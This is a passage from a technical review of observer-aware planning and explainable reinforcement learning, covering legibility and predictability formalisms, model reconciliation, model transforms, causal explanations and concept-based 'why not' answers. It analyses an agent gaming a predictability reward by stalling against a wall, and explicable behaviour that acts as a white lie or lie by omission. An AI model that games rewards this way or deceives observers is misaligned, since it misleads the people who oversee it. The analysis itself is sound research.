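Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, let parts of the scene be hidden. At each step the observer receives an observation o, such as the robot's position if it is in view and nothing if it isn't. They maintain a belief over complete states, including where the robot is and what goal it has:

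b′(s′) ∝ Σ P(o | a, s′) · T(s′ | s, a) · π̂(a | s) · b(s), summed over s and a

The agent sees everything, including the observer's observations, so it can calculate this belief too. One formalism covers all three properties because it treats a goal as a hidden part of the state and the next action as a target variable. Any observer-aware process with the Bayesian update above can be rewritten in this form, and the problem is still PSPACE-complete.

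Some of the resulting behaviour is odd. In one maze, a legible agent on its way to the left-hand goal repeatedly steps in and out of view at the leftmost visible square, because each appearance there raises the observer's belief that it is heading for that goal. No one has tested whether people would read this as a sign of the agent's goal or as a malfunction.

The most instructive failure concerns action predictability. In a maze with only three visible squares, the normal route crosses an empty room, where the agent's moves are hard to guess. An agent rewarded only for being predicted goes to another part of the maze and keeps choosing "down" without moving. The observer believes that it is in a square where "down" is the right move, so they guess correctly every time. (Lepers and colleagues identify this square as (B,2), which they also list as visible. One of the two labels is probably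 a slip.)

In a smaller version of the delivery robot example, the robot starts on a landing that the observer can't see. To go on, it has to step right into a hidden doorway and then down into the lobby, where the observer would see it. The observer thinks the robot makes the correct move with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise pauses. Suppose the observer makes three wrong guesses on average while the robot crosses the lobby.

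The robot instead stays on the landing and keeps pushing down against the wall. After n steps without a sighting, the observer considers two explanations:

- The robot paused every time and is still on the landing. The probability of this is 0.1ⁿ.
- The robot moved right once, paused on the other steps and is now in the doorway. The probability of this is n × 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ⁻¹.

The doorway is therefore 9n times as likely as the landing, so the observer is 90% sure of it after one step and 98.9% sure after ten. They guess "right" at the first step and "down" at every later one. Only the first guess is wrong, compared with three wrong guesses if the robot crosses the lobby. The robot stays on the landing forever, while the observer keeps guessing its actions correctly and expecting it to appear at any moment.

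Lepers, Thomas and Buffet fix the problem in their maze by adding the task reward, which includes a penalty of 0.01 per move and 1 for hitting a wall. They argue that a run that never ends then has an infinite total penalty. But their experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, under which a penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to at most 1. On the landing, the move penalty alone would not be enough, because the agent would lose about 2 in total by staying and about 2.9 by crossing the lobby. The wall penalty makes staying unattractive, since it can add up to 100.

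The observer's model is also unrealistic, because a person who had waited a while would suspect that something was wrong. If the observer initially assigned a 1% probability to the robot being stuck, that probability would rise to 5% after two steps without a sighting and to 73% after four.

### One belief over possible models

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, build this kind of suspicion into their definitions. Their observer has a probability for each of several models of the agent, which may differ in goals, costs or abilities. One further hypothesis, M₀, is the "random agent" of their earlier account, which stands for any model the observer hasn't thought of. After each step, the observer updates these probabilities on the behaviour so far, and the agent incurs a cost:

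- for explicability, P(M₀ | behaviour so far);
- for legibility, 1 − P(the real goal | behaviour so far), or the same for another feature of the model;
- for predictability, 1 − P(what the agent will actually do next, to the end | behaviour so far).

The agent minimises a weighted sum of these costs over the run. The printed formula for predictability averages over models using the observer's initial probabilities, but it should use the updated ones, since the behaviour so far has made some models less likely.

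Earlier definitions are special cases of this framework. Work on explicability usually assumed that the observer had one explicit model, which left no goal to infer. Work on legibility gave M₀ a probability of zero, so the observer could never be surprised. When M₀ has a nonzero probability, an inexplicable plan is also illegible. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an office robot that is delivering coffee, while the observer thinks it may be delivering either coffee or mail. Under the older definition of legibility, the most legible choice is a very roundabout route that could not end with the mail. When M₀ is included, the observer who sees that route may conclude that the robot is doing something else.

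Under this formulation, some explicable behaviour is also mildly deceptive. If the agent's real model is not among those the observer considers, acting as the observer expects reinforces a false belief. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie. They suggest that the agent could limit itself to behaviours that are optimal for it, which they call a lie by omission.

This account explains what the properties mean more fully than the observer-aware decision process does, but it gives less guidance on how to achieve them and offers no algorithm. Sreedharan and colleagues note that the cost of an intermediate step can depend on the rest of the path, so a planner can calculate it only once the path is complete.

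### When the three properties conflict

In the lobby example, going straight has probability 0.5 under either goal. Stepping left has probability 0.3 if the goal is the office and 0.05 if it is the archive. Under either goal, the robot has a 0.15 chance of turning into a service passage, whose door locks behind it. The observer initially assigns probability 0.45 to each goal and 0.1 to a random agent, which takes each of the four actions equally often. The robot's real goal is the office.

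| First move | Belief in a random agent | Belief in the office | Equally short routes left | Probability of the route it then takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight on | 0.05 | 0.47 | 20 | 0.02 |
| left | 0.14 | 0.74 | 10 | 0.07 |
| service passage | 0.16 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |

An explicable robot goes straight on, a legible one steps left and a predictable one takes the passage. Counting the wrong guesses of an observer who already knows the goal also favors the passage as the predictable choice. Turning into it causes one wrong guess, after which the observer can predict every step, while going straight causes at least 1.5. The maze study found a similar conflict among real people, who often said the predictable robot's first choice of route was surprising.

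Miura and Zilberstein handle such conflicts by combining the rewards. In one of their mazes, an agent rewarded only for legibility makes a large detour, and adding the explicability reward makes the detour smaller. In the lobby, if the reward is the belief in the office minus w times the belief in a random agent, the robot steps left when w is below about 3.2 and goes straight when w is above that. The formalism doesn't determine w, and Sreedharan and colleagues also leave the combined cost function open. Their M₀ limits how strange a legible action can be, but it doesn't rank the properties.

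An agent can also send messages. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) lets the agent choose a message along with each action. In the paper's example, an agent heads north-east towards a green square, one of five possible goals. Its movement gradually rules out two of the others. It then signals "green" and "square", which together rule out the remaining two. The messages save it a detour, but the observer has to understand and mostly believe them, and finding the best combination of messages and actions is still PSPACE-complete.

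### Using these formalisms with a learned policy

All the observer-based methods need π̂, the policy that the observer expects. The experiments computed it by solving small grid or block-stacking tasks with known transitions. For a larger task, one could train a network for each goal, but the resulting policies would reflect the agent's experience rather than the observer's beliefs.

If a good π̂ is available, some of the rewards don't require the transition probabilities. The reward for action predictability needs only the current state and π̂, so an agent could maximise it with model-free learning. Legibility and explicability also need the observer's current belief as an extra input to the policy. When the observer sees every action and expects the same transitions for every type, the agent can update this belief from π̂ alone. The agent needs transition probabilities if the observer guesses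 states, can't see actions or sees only part of the scene. It could learn them, as the entropy-rate method does, but errors in the learned model would distort its estimate of the observer's belief.

Measuring the predictability of a finished policy is much easier, because it needs no model. Researchers can show people a run, pause it before each step and ask what the agent will do next, whatever kind of network chooses the actions. The maze results suggest also varying how long people watch the agent beforehand, since a policy that looks erratic at first may become easy to guess.

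## What is lost when an agent has no explicit model

Model reconciliation requires a model, although measuring how predictable a policy is does not. Reconciliation worked for the Fetch, the robot that had to tuck in its arm before moving, because four conditions held.

| Condition | The Fetch | A model-free policy | Partial replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can inspect the agent model | written preconditions and effects | only network weights | a simulator, a learned transition model or recorded runs |
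| The observer knows the model's terms | "hand tucked" | pixels or sensor readings | features or messages that people write by hand |
| The behaviour follows from the model | the planner derived the plan from it | training adjusted the weights to raise the return | retraining in a changed environment, or changing signals inside the network |
| Someone can check the correction | the planner solves the corrected observer model | nobody has written down an observer model | people's reactions, or a program that predicts them |

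These replacements are weaker than an explicit model. A simulator can run the ramp a thousand times, but no one can conclude that the ramp is safe unless someone thinks to count slips. A transition model learned from the robot's own runs is unreliable in places the robot rarely goes, and the observer's alternative is often in one of those places.

The hardest condition to replace is that the behaviour follows from the model. Suppose the corridor door was locked throughout the delivery robot's training. The robot learned to climb the ramp, and it would keep climbing it even if the ramp became slippery. "The ramp is safe" is true and would satisfy the observer, but it isn't why this robot takes the ramp. Any substitute for model reconciliation should be able to distinguish this robot from one that tried both routes and settled on the better one.

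### Predicting which messages help

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) does not use an observer model. Despite the title, the agent has an explicit Markov decision process, and only the user's beliefs are unknown.

One example is a warehouse robot that sometimes makes a detour to a docking station, where it recharges and where inspectors check fragile boxes. A new employee finds the detour odd. Telling the employee that the station recharges the robot won't help if they believe the battery is full. Knowing which action puzzles someone therefore doesn't reveal which of their beliefs is wrong.

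The method starts with a list of messages, each stating some part of the agent model, such as "the robot slips on grey cells with probability 0.25". Users see a random selection of messages and then a run, and they label each step as explicable or not. A program learns from the labels to predict L(step, M), which is 1 if a user who has read the messages M would find the step explicable and 0 otherwise. To explain a run, it looks for the set of messages that minimises

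cost(M) + α · Σ (1 − L(step, M)), summed over the steps of the run

Suppose all four of the delivery robot's steps on the ramp puzzle the observer, and one message would make them all explicable. The penalty is then 4α for staying silent and 1 for sending the message, so the robot should send it if α is above 0.25.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on 45 online workers who watched the warehouse robot carry a fragile box. They excluded seven who found nothing odd in the first run. A decision tree trained on the other 38 people's labels reached a cross-validated score of 0.935. It predicted that "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1" would be a sufficient explanation on its own, because people could work out that the box must be fragile. The formal definition of a complete explanation would have required a longer explanation.

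The score is hard to interpret because Sreedharan and colleagues don't report how often people called a step explicable. If people did so 90% of the time, a program that always answered "explicable" would score 0.9. The method also depends on users having similar beliefs, which the researchers encouraged by teaching all participants the same facts beforehand.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that their method doesn't require the messages to be true. In their experiments, the messages were true because they came from the agent's explicit model. For a learned policy, the method would still pick whichever message removed the most puzzlement with the least communication, so it would give the same explanation for the locked-door robot as for the other one.

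### Changing the environment instead of the observer

Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, leave the observer's beliefs unchanged and look for a change to the environment that would make the agent do what the observer expected. In their example, a taxi drives to a fuel station before fetching its passenger, and the observer doesn't know that it needs fuel. The program first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but the taxi still goes to the fuel station. The program then removes the need for fuel and retrains the taxi again, and it goes straight to the passenger, so the fuel requirement is the explanation.

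The changes, called transforms, include deleting a precondition, ignoring an effect, and making an action with random outcomes always produce the most likely one. The program searches through sequences of transforms, starting with the smallest total change. For each sequence, it retrains the agent with its original learning algorithm and checks whether the new policy matches the observer's expectations in every state where the observer has any.

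Retraining at every step takes a lot of computation. With 20 possible transforms, there are 1,350 combinations of up to three, even if order doesn't matter. In the experiments, training for one environment took at least 600,000 episodes. Finkelstein and colleagues save time by starting each training run from an earlier policy, and by testing transforms in groups and dropping any group that makes no difference. In one of their 12 environments, the full search took more than seven times as long as the search with these shortcuts.

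The faster version had a satisfaction ratio of at least 84% in every single-agent task. Finkelstein and colleagues describe this ratio both as the share of states in which the policies agree and as the share of problems solved. If it is the share of states, anything below 100% falls short of their definition of an explanation. The observers were also simulated, so the experiments don't show whether people find the transforms informative.

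This substitute handles the locked-door robot best. If the program makes the ramp slippery and repeats the original training with the door still locked, the robot will still climb the ramp, so the program can reject "the ramp is safe" as the explanation. The method shows that training with the same algorithm in a different environment would have produced the expected policy, but it doesn't describe how the finished network chooses an action.

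Finkelstein and colleagues accept that the results depend on a sensible choice of transforms. For example, a transform that blocked the ramp altogether would also send an ordinary robot down the corridor, and the resulting explanation, "nothing is blocking the ramp", would be true but useless. The explainer also needs a symbolic description of the environment or a learned transition model, even though the agent has neither.

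### Causal explanations

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, build a separate model to explain the actions of a model-free agent. A person draws a graph of which variables affect which others, and labels each arrow with the action that produces the effect. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, building barracks increases the number of barracks, which lets the agent train more soldiers, who destroy enemy units. During training, regression on the agent's experience estimates the size of each effect.

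To answer "why did the agent build supply depots?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It names the variable that the action changes first and those that lead directly to the reward. To answer "why not barracks?", it compares the chains for the two actions and reports where they differ. In the paper's example, the answer is that having more supply depots is better because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

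Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people, who watched clips of an agent playing and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.9 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.2 |
| Variables that an action is likely to increase | 9.0 |
| None | 8.5 |

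The causal explanations did significantly better than the last two, but the gain was modest, since someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8. The causal explanations did not significantly increase trust.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a successor to this work, identifies the causal model's main weakness. Because the model describes the environment, it can explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. For example, it would give a sensible causal explanation for the locked-door robot climbing the ramp.

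The successor therefore adds a small decision tree that imitates the policy, a stand-in model of the kind a later section examines. It also adds a recurrent network that predicts the "distal" action, a later action that the present one makes possible. The idea came from 240 explanations that people wrote about a StarCraft agent, many of which mentioned what the agent would do next. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the agent's action. For the causal model, it gives the result from the best of three regression methods.

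| Task | Causal model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86% | 97% |
| MountainCar | 70% | 89% |
| Taxi | 74% | 82% |
| LunarLander | 72% | 73% |
| BipedalWalker | 57% | 68% |
| StarCraft II | 95% | 97% |

The tree is closer to the policy, but the method leaves out part of what it shows. It reports only the variables in the tree's decision that also lie on the causal chain drawn by a person, because the others are "not causally relevant" to the action. However, a learned policy can respond to irrelevant variables. If the delivery robot took the ramp only when the lobby lights were on, the lights would appear in the tree and the filter would remove them from the explanation.

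In a study with 90 people, the new explanations led to more correct answers than the causal ones in all three scenarios, but the difference was significant only in a collaborative building task (81% against 50%). In that task, participants had to answer what they should do next, not what the agent would do. The result is therefore good evidence that naming the next step helps a teammate, but weaker evidence that people understood the policy.

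Another limitation, which Saulières also notes, is that the graph is drawn by hand. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes a method that learns the graph from data. Someone must still specify the environment's variables, so the problem of shared terms remains.

Persiani and Hellström avoid transition models. Their learned agent consists only of a policy, a state and an action, so an explanation can correct only the observer's belief about which policy the agent has. They propose highlighting the parts of the input that most affect the choice of action. They have not yet tested this numerically, and they warn that it may not suit people who know nothing about the underlying model. For the delivery robot, the highlighting could show that the ramp matters to the robot's choice, but not that the ramp is safe.

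### Reading a model out of the policy

All of these methods supply a model from outside the agent. But a theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that a sufficiently capable policy already encodes one, and a small example shows how a researcher could extract it.

Suppose a ramp causes a slip 30% of the time and a researcher wants to recover this number. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left and then slip on at most k of its next ten climbs, or turn right and then slip on more than k. The robot can't influence the slips, so its best choice is the likelier branch, and the researcher can tell which branch that is from the first turn.

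| k | Chance of at most k slips | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | left |

The best choice switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate may choose wrongly at k = 2 or k = 3, where the two branches are fairly close. Its switch could come anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

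The theorem's assumptions make this procedure possible. The robot must be able to return to the ramp from anywhere, have at least two actions to signal its choice, and face slip probabilities that don't change over time. Most importantly, it must be good at every such goal.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, show how demanding that last assumption is. They consider deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any permitted failure rate below 100% there is some long enough goal on which it does worse. Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, and for a certified transition with true probability p, the error is at most

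1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ · p(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

where n is the depth of the goals and δ, which must be below 0.5, is the permitted failure rate on goals about that transition. For n = 100, δ = 0.01 and p = 0.5, this gives 0.008, compared with 0.07 from the original bound. But their algorithm needs the true probability as an input, so it checks whether the agent's choices agree with a number that someone has already measured. An engineer who has tested the ramp could use it this way. Outside the certified transitions, Lu and colleagues prove that any model consistent with the agent's behaviour must differ substantially from the real environment.

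Even perfectly extracting a model from an agent's policy wouldn't show that the agent acts because of that model. A planner that consults an explicit model has the same policy as a huge table that lists the planner's choice for every goal and history. Extraction uses only the policy, so it recovers the same model from both. But changing one entry in the planner's model would change many of its choices, and no single entry in the table has that effect.

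Richens and colleagues make a related criticism of older theorems that fit beliefs and preferences to behaviour. Such a theorem may assign a model and preferences even to an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. Their own theorem recovers the environment's true dynamics, but explaining a mistaken agent requires the dynamics that the agent acts on. They show that their algorithm also recovers these if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model. This result assumes what is in question, that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it.

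### Plans inside a model-free network

Looking inside the network can provide the missing evidence. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, here four of each on an 8 × 8 board. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned without a model, but it plays better when it has extra time to compute before moving, as a planner would.

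Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They tested for this in three steps:

1. For each square, they asked whether the network's activity encodes the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board, so the information came from the network's own computation.
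2. They decoded the predictions for the whole board while the agent was computing. The predicted pushes formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one example, the agent dropped an appealing route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one. Paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time.
3. They changed the internal signals that represent the plan. The agent then formed and carried out the plan that the researchers had inserted.

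Extraction from behaviour lacks the last step, which shows that the plan affects the actions. Richens and colleagues object that using such interventions to establish a world model risks circularity, since an agent that adapts correctly to them must already have a causal model. That objection is fair when a general theorem assumes correct adaptation. In an experiment on one network, though, the researchers don't assume that the agent will follow the inserted plan, and it might not have done so.

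The plan still contains less information than a symbolic model. It can support an explanation such as "the agent pushed this box left to get it to the far target". It doesn't contain the rule that boxes can be pushed but not pulled, which a beginner might need in order to see why the agent took a longer route. The evidence is also limited, because it comes from one agent whose internal layers have the same grid layout as the board, and because the researchers had to guess in advance which concepts to look for.

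### Explaining behaviour alone

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the behaviour instead of a model. It defines a behaviour measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy, where a higher number means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. A behaviour, in this sense, consists of actions, recurs across many runs, comes in degrees, and concerns only some situations.

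They argue that explanations of single actions are too narrow and explanations of whole policies too broad. In one of their examples, a music service plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. Each choice of the song might be reasonable, so only its frequency needs explaining, and the service's many good recommendations are irrelevant.

For the delivery robot, a suitable measure is the average probability of taking the ramp minus that of taking the corridor, over a fixed set of recorded situations at the fork. If the ramp has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 in three such situations and the corridor has the remaining probability in each, the measure is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Computing it requires no transition model and no new runs. Because it is a smooth function of the network's weights, researchers can also calculate how each weight affects it. However, the fixed set may include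 situations the robot never reaches, or leave out those where its behaviour matters most.

Rachum and colleagues propose adapting three existing methods to explain why a measure is high. The first finds the training experiences that contributed most to it, the second finds the most influential features of the state, and the third finds the smallest change to the policy that would bring the measure to a chosen value. They haven't implemented any of them.

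The search through training experiences could expose the locked-door robot, whose experience contains no trips down the corridor. But telling the observer which training runs produced the habit would not change their belief that the ramp is slippery. The observer is asking about the world as well as the policy, and a behaviour measure covers only the latter.

A measure of behaviour could make the search for transforms less rigid. Finkelstein and colleagues require the retrained policy to match the observer's expectation exactly, and they suggest looser criteria as future work. Researchers could instead retrain the robot several times with a slippery ramp and compare its preference for the ramp before and after. If the preference fell from 0.6 to 0.1, that would mean the ramp's safety accounts for much of it, even if the robot still took the ramp slightly more often than the corridor.

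## Answering "why not?" in the user's own words

The delivery robot's observer might ask why the robot doesn't take the corridor. The corridor is their foil, the alternative they have in mind. A program needs to answer in terms the observer understands, but a learned agent's pixels or sensor readings don't supply those terms. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* calls this problem vocabulary mismatch.

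In *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), the user names the concepts that seem to matter, and a program trains a classifier for each one from examples of states where it does and doesn't hold. The user then proposes an alternative plan, or foil. The program runs the foil in the agent's simulator and looks for a reason, stated in the user's concepts, why it fails or costs more than the agent's plan. The method works with any simulator that lets the program sample states and actions and see what happens next.

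The running example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down from a platform, jump over a skull and reach a key, at a total cost of 20. A user might propose two foils:

- Walk left instead of jumping. In the simulator the player runs into the skull and the move fails.
- Attack the skull, a move that the researchers added for illustration. This works, but it costs at least 500.

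The agent needs a missing precondition to refute the first foil and a lower bound on cost to refute the second. If a foil is as good as the agent's plan, there is nothing to refute, and the agent could adopt it.

### Finding the missing precondition

The program needs a concept that is false where "move left" fails but true wherever it works. It first lists every concept that is false in the failing state, including negations such as "no skull on the left". It then makes random moves from states in the plan or the foil to collect nearby states. Whenever "move left" works in one of them, the program deletes the listed concepts that are false there. With a vocabulary of four concepts, the search might go like this:

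| Sampled state | Does "move left" work? | Concepts still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| (start of search) | | no skull on the left, on the top platform, on a ladder, holding the key |
| on the top platform | yes | no skull on the left, on the top platform |
| halfway up a ladder | no | no skull on the left, on the top platform |
| on the lowest floor, skull far away | yes | no skull on the left |

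The failed move on the ladder doesn't rule out any candidate precondition, because some other precondition may have been missing. The user learns that moving left failed because "no skull on the left" was false. The program reports only one missing precondition even if there are several, because research suggests that people prefer selective explanations.

If the user had never mentioned the skull, the last sample would have emptied the list. An empty list means that none of the user's concepts is, by itself, the missing precondition. The precondition may be a combination such as "A or B", which the program can build from existing concepts without asking the user for more. Otherwise, the vocabulary is too small. To get a missing concept, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest showing the user a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect the agent, and asking what is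 relevant there. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (2022) deals with a related case, where a user's preference involves a concept the agent lacks. Its system learns the concept during the interaction, using causal links to concepts it already has.

### Finding a lower bound on the cost

For the second foil, the program looks for statements of the form "this action costs at least k when these concepts hold". The bound k is the lowest cost among the samples where the concepts held.

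Suppose attacking costs 500 next to the skull and 1 anywhere else. The concept "on the lowest floor" gives a bound of 1, because the player can attack empty air there. "Skull on the left" gives a bound of 500. The program picks the concept with the highest bound at each step of the foil and adds up the bounds. If the total exceeds 20, the cost of the agent's plan, the search stops. Otherwise the program tries pairs of concepts, then larger sets. If even the full vocabulary doesn't bring the total above 20, the program again reports that the vocabulary is too small.

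The bounds can only fall as more samples come in, so a search with too few samples tends to exaggerate the foil's cost.

### How confident the program is

With perfect classifiers, one counterexample is enough to delete a concept. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the program instead keeps a probability for each concept and deletes it only when that probability drops below 0.01. When the action works and the concept is present, the probability P that the concept is a precondition rises to

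P / ( P + f · (1 − P) )

where f is the share of all states in which the concept holds. A precondition must be present whenever the action works, while an irrelevant concept is present only with its usual frequency f. Starting from P = 0.5, a concept that holds in 20% of states rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 after one such sample. A concept that holds in 90% of states rises only to 0.53.

If the classifier reports the concept as absent although the action worked, P falls. Suppose the classifier has a 1% error rate in both directions and f is 0.9. It would then miss a true precondition with probability 0.01 and report an irrelevant concept as absent with probability 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108. P drops from 0.5 to 0.01 / 0.118 = 0.085. A second such report lowers P to 0.0085, and the program deletes the concept.

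These formulas assume that an irrelevant concept is as common in states where the action works as elsewhere. In their experiments, Sreedharan and colleagues also assumed that concepts are independent. This saves them from estimating how likely each concept is given all the others, but if a concept merely accompanies the real precondition, it overstates the probability that the concept is a precondition too. If such a concept holds in half of all states and in every state where the action works, sampling five states where the action works raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.97. A calculation that took the other concepts into account would leave it at 0.5, because the concept is expected whenever the real precondition holds.

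The researchers checked the first assumption on a version of Sokoban. The frequency of irrelevant concepts differed by at most 0.018 between states where an action worked and states in general. The matching assumption for costs was less accurate, with differences of up to about 0.11. They did not test independence between concepts, because many concepts that users named were clearly correlated or even meant the same thing.

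### Tests of the search

The tests covered four foils in Montezuma's Revenge and three in variants of Sokoban. In one variant, each push of the box carries a penalty of 10 instead of 1 unless the player has first turned on a switch. In another, pushing from a pink square carries a penalty of 10. The researchers chose the Montezuma concepts themselves. For Sokoban, they asked 13 graduate students to play and describe what seemed relevant, and kept 18 concepts for the switch game and 32 for the pink-square game.

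The classifiers were right more than 99% of the time on average, but a third of the examples used to train and test each one were positive, whereas the rarest concept in Montezuma's Revenge held in only 0.05% of states. At that frequency, a false-alarm rate of just 0.3% would make six out of seven detections wrong. Classifier errors did delete some correct preconditions and empty the list, so the researchers used the version with probabilities.

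With that version, the search found the correct fact in every case. Its confidence ranged from above 0.99 for the Sokoban costs down to 0.51 for one Montezuma foil. (The appendix gives an average of 0.504 for a group of three foils that includes this one, so one of the figures must be slightly off.)

The correct concept was the only one left after about 100 samples, yet its confidence was only 0.51. One reason is that the precondition was a very common concept, so observing it provided almost no evidence. For a concept that holds in 99.95% of states, 100 supporting samples raise the probability from 0.5 to only 0.51. The formula also calculates each concept's probability separately, ignoring the elimination of the others. If the user's list were certain to contain the missing precondition, the only remaining concept would be almost certain to be correct.

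### Tests with people

In the first study, people saw a concept explanation next to a simpler one and chose the more useful. For preconditions, the simpler explanation showed the failed action and the state where it failed, and 19 of 20 people preferred the concept explanation. For costs, the simpler explanation listed the cost of each step of the foil. The number who preferred the concept explanation is 16 of 20 in the main results but 14 in the appendix. A count of 16 would be strong evidence of a preference (one-sided p = 0.006), while 14 would fall just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.058). The published p-value of 0.03 matches neither count.

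On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at about 3.5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs. The few who said what was missing mostly wanted to know more about the game's rules, such as which actions would have worked.

In the second study, people played the Sokoban game with the switch and received an explanation whenever they tried an action whose precondition was not met. One group got concept explanations and the other got saliency maps from a trained agent.

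| | Concept explanations | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 25 |
| Average time to solve | 44 seconds | 134 seconds |
| Average number of steps | 36 | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps), but a few very slow players probably account for part of the gap in time. The margin of error for the saliency group's time, ±62 seconds, implies a standard deviation of around 150 seconds, which is impossible if everyone finished within the three minutes they had been asked to take. The researchers also discarded 12 of 60 responses because those participants hadn't reported looking at the explanation. If people who found an explanation useless were less likely to report looking at it, discarding their responses would have made the less useful kind of explanation look better than it was.

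The result suggests that telling people a rule of the game helps them play it more than highlighting part of the screen does. The participants were solving the puzzle themselves, so the study did not measure whether they understood an agent's choices.

### Explaining by expected consequences

An earlier method also simulates the foil, but it tells the user what would happen rather than which precondition is missing. Its developers, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, let the user describe a whole strategy, such as "go right until you hit a wall, then go up". The program turns this into a foil policy by adding a bonus to the agent's estimated returns:

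Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_bonus(s, a)

The bonus favours the actions the user asked about and fades with distance from the current state, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy. Because the agent still chooses actions in its usual way, the simulation shows how it would behave if it leaned towards the user's suggestion. The program then simulates both policies, translates the results into concepts and outcomes the user understands, and reports those that only the agent's own policy produces.

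The bonus formula, as printed, doesn't have the effect van der Waa and colleagues intend. It makes the bonus proportional to the immediate reward of the foil action minus that of the agent's own action. For the delivery robot, both rewards are −1, so the bonus is zero and the "foil" policy still takes the ramp. To send the robot down the corridor, the bonus at the fork has to exceed 3, the difference between the two routes' returns.

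In a pilot study, 82 people compared ready-made explanations for a small grid with traps and a monster. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole strategy and contained more information. Van der Waa and colleagues note that explaining a single step may have seemed trivial in such a simple task. The researchers asked people which explanations they thought helped them most, but didn't check what they had understood.

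### What these answers leave out

Suppose we use both methods to explain to the observer why the robot doesn't take the corridor. The search for a cost bound would find that each corridor step costs at least 1, so seven steps cost more than the ramp's four. The observer already knows this, and it doesn't address the slips they expect on the ramp. The comparison of consequences wouldn't help either, because the robot arrives without slipping on both routes. If the only outcomes in the vocabulary are "arrives" and "slips", there is no difference to report.

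Sreedharan and colleagues describe their method as model reconciliation with an empty observer model. The method can refute the foil, but it can't identify which of the observer's beliefs led to it. They suggest that the agent could also demonstrate its own plan and list the concepts that hold at each step, so the observer would at least see it climb without slipping.

Both methods also leave out the policy's reasons. *Bridging the Gap* takes every fact in its explanations from the simulator and assumes that the agent's decision procedure is sound for that model. That is reasonable for a planner but may be false for a trained network. The locked-door robot from the previous section would get the same explanation as one that had tried both routes. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that doesn't act according to its model could win undeserved trust. They note that the explanation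 can still serve as a "preference account", a reason why one course of action is better than another, however the agent arrived at it. That may be enough for a user who is planning with the agent.

A different kind of "what if" question examines the policy more directly. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes methods that keep the policy fixed and look for a similar state in which it would act differently. Such a search could reveal that the locked-door robot would climb even a slippery ramp. According to the paper, researchers have so far tried these methods only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

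### Concepts that confirm a wrong belief

Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from a user's own concepts can easily confirm what the user already thinks. If no concepts survive, the user can tell that the vocabulary is too small, but if a wrong concept happens to survive, the user may not notice.

An irrelevant concept can survive the search by luck. Suppose the user never named the skull but did name an irrelevant concept that is false in the failing state and true in 99% of states. It has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being present in all 100 samples where the action works. If it is, the formula raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.73, well above the 0.51 of the correct answer in the Montezuma test. A confidence threshold between the two would accept the wrong explanation and reject the right one. Part of the problem is the high starting probability. Starting at 0.05, which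 suits a list of 20 concepts with one real precondition, would bring the wrong concept to only 0.13. More samples would also help.

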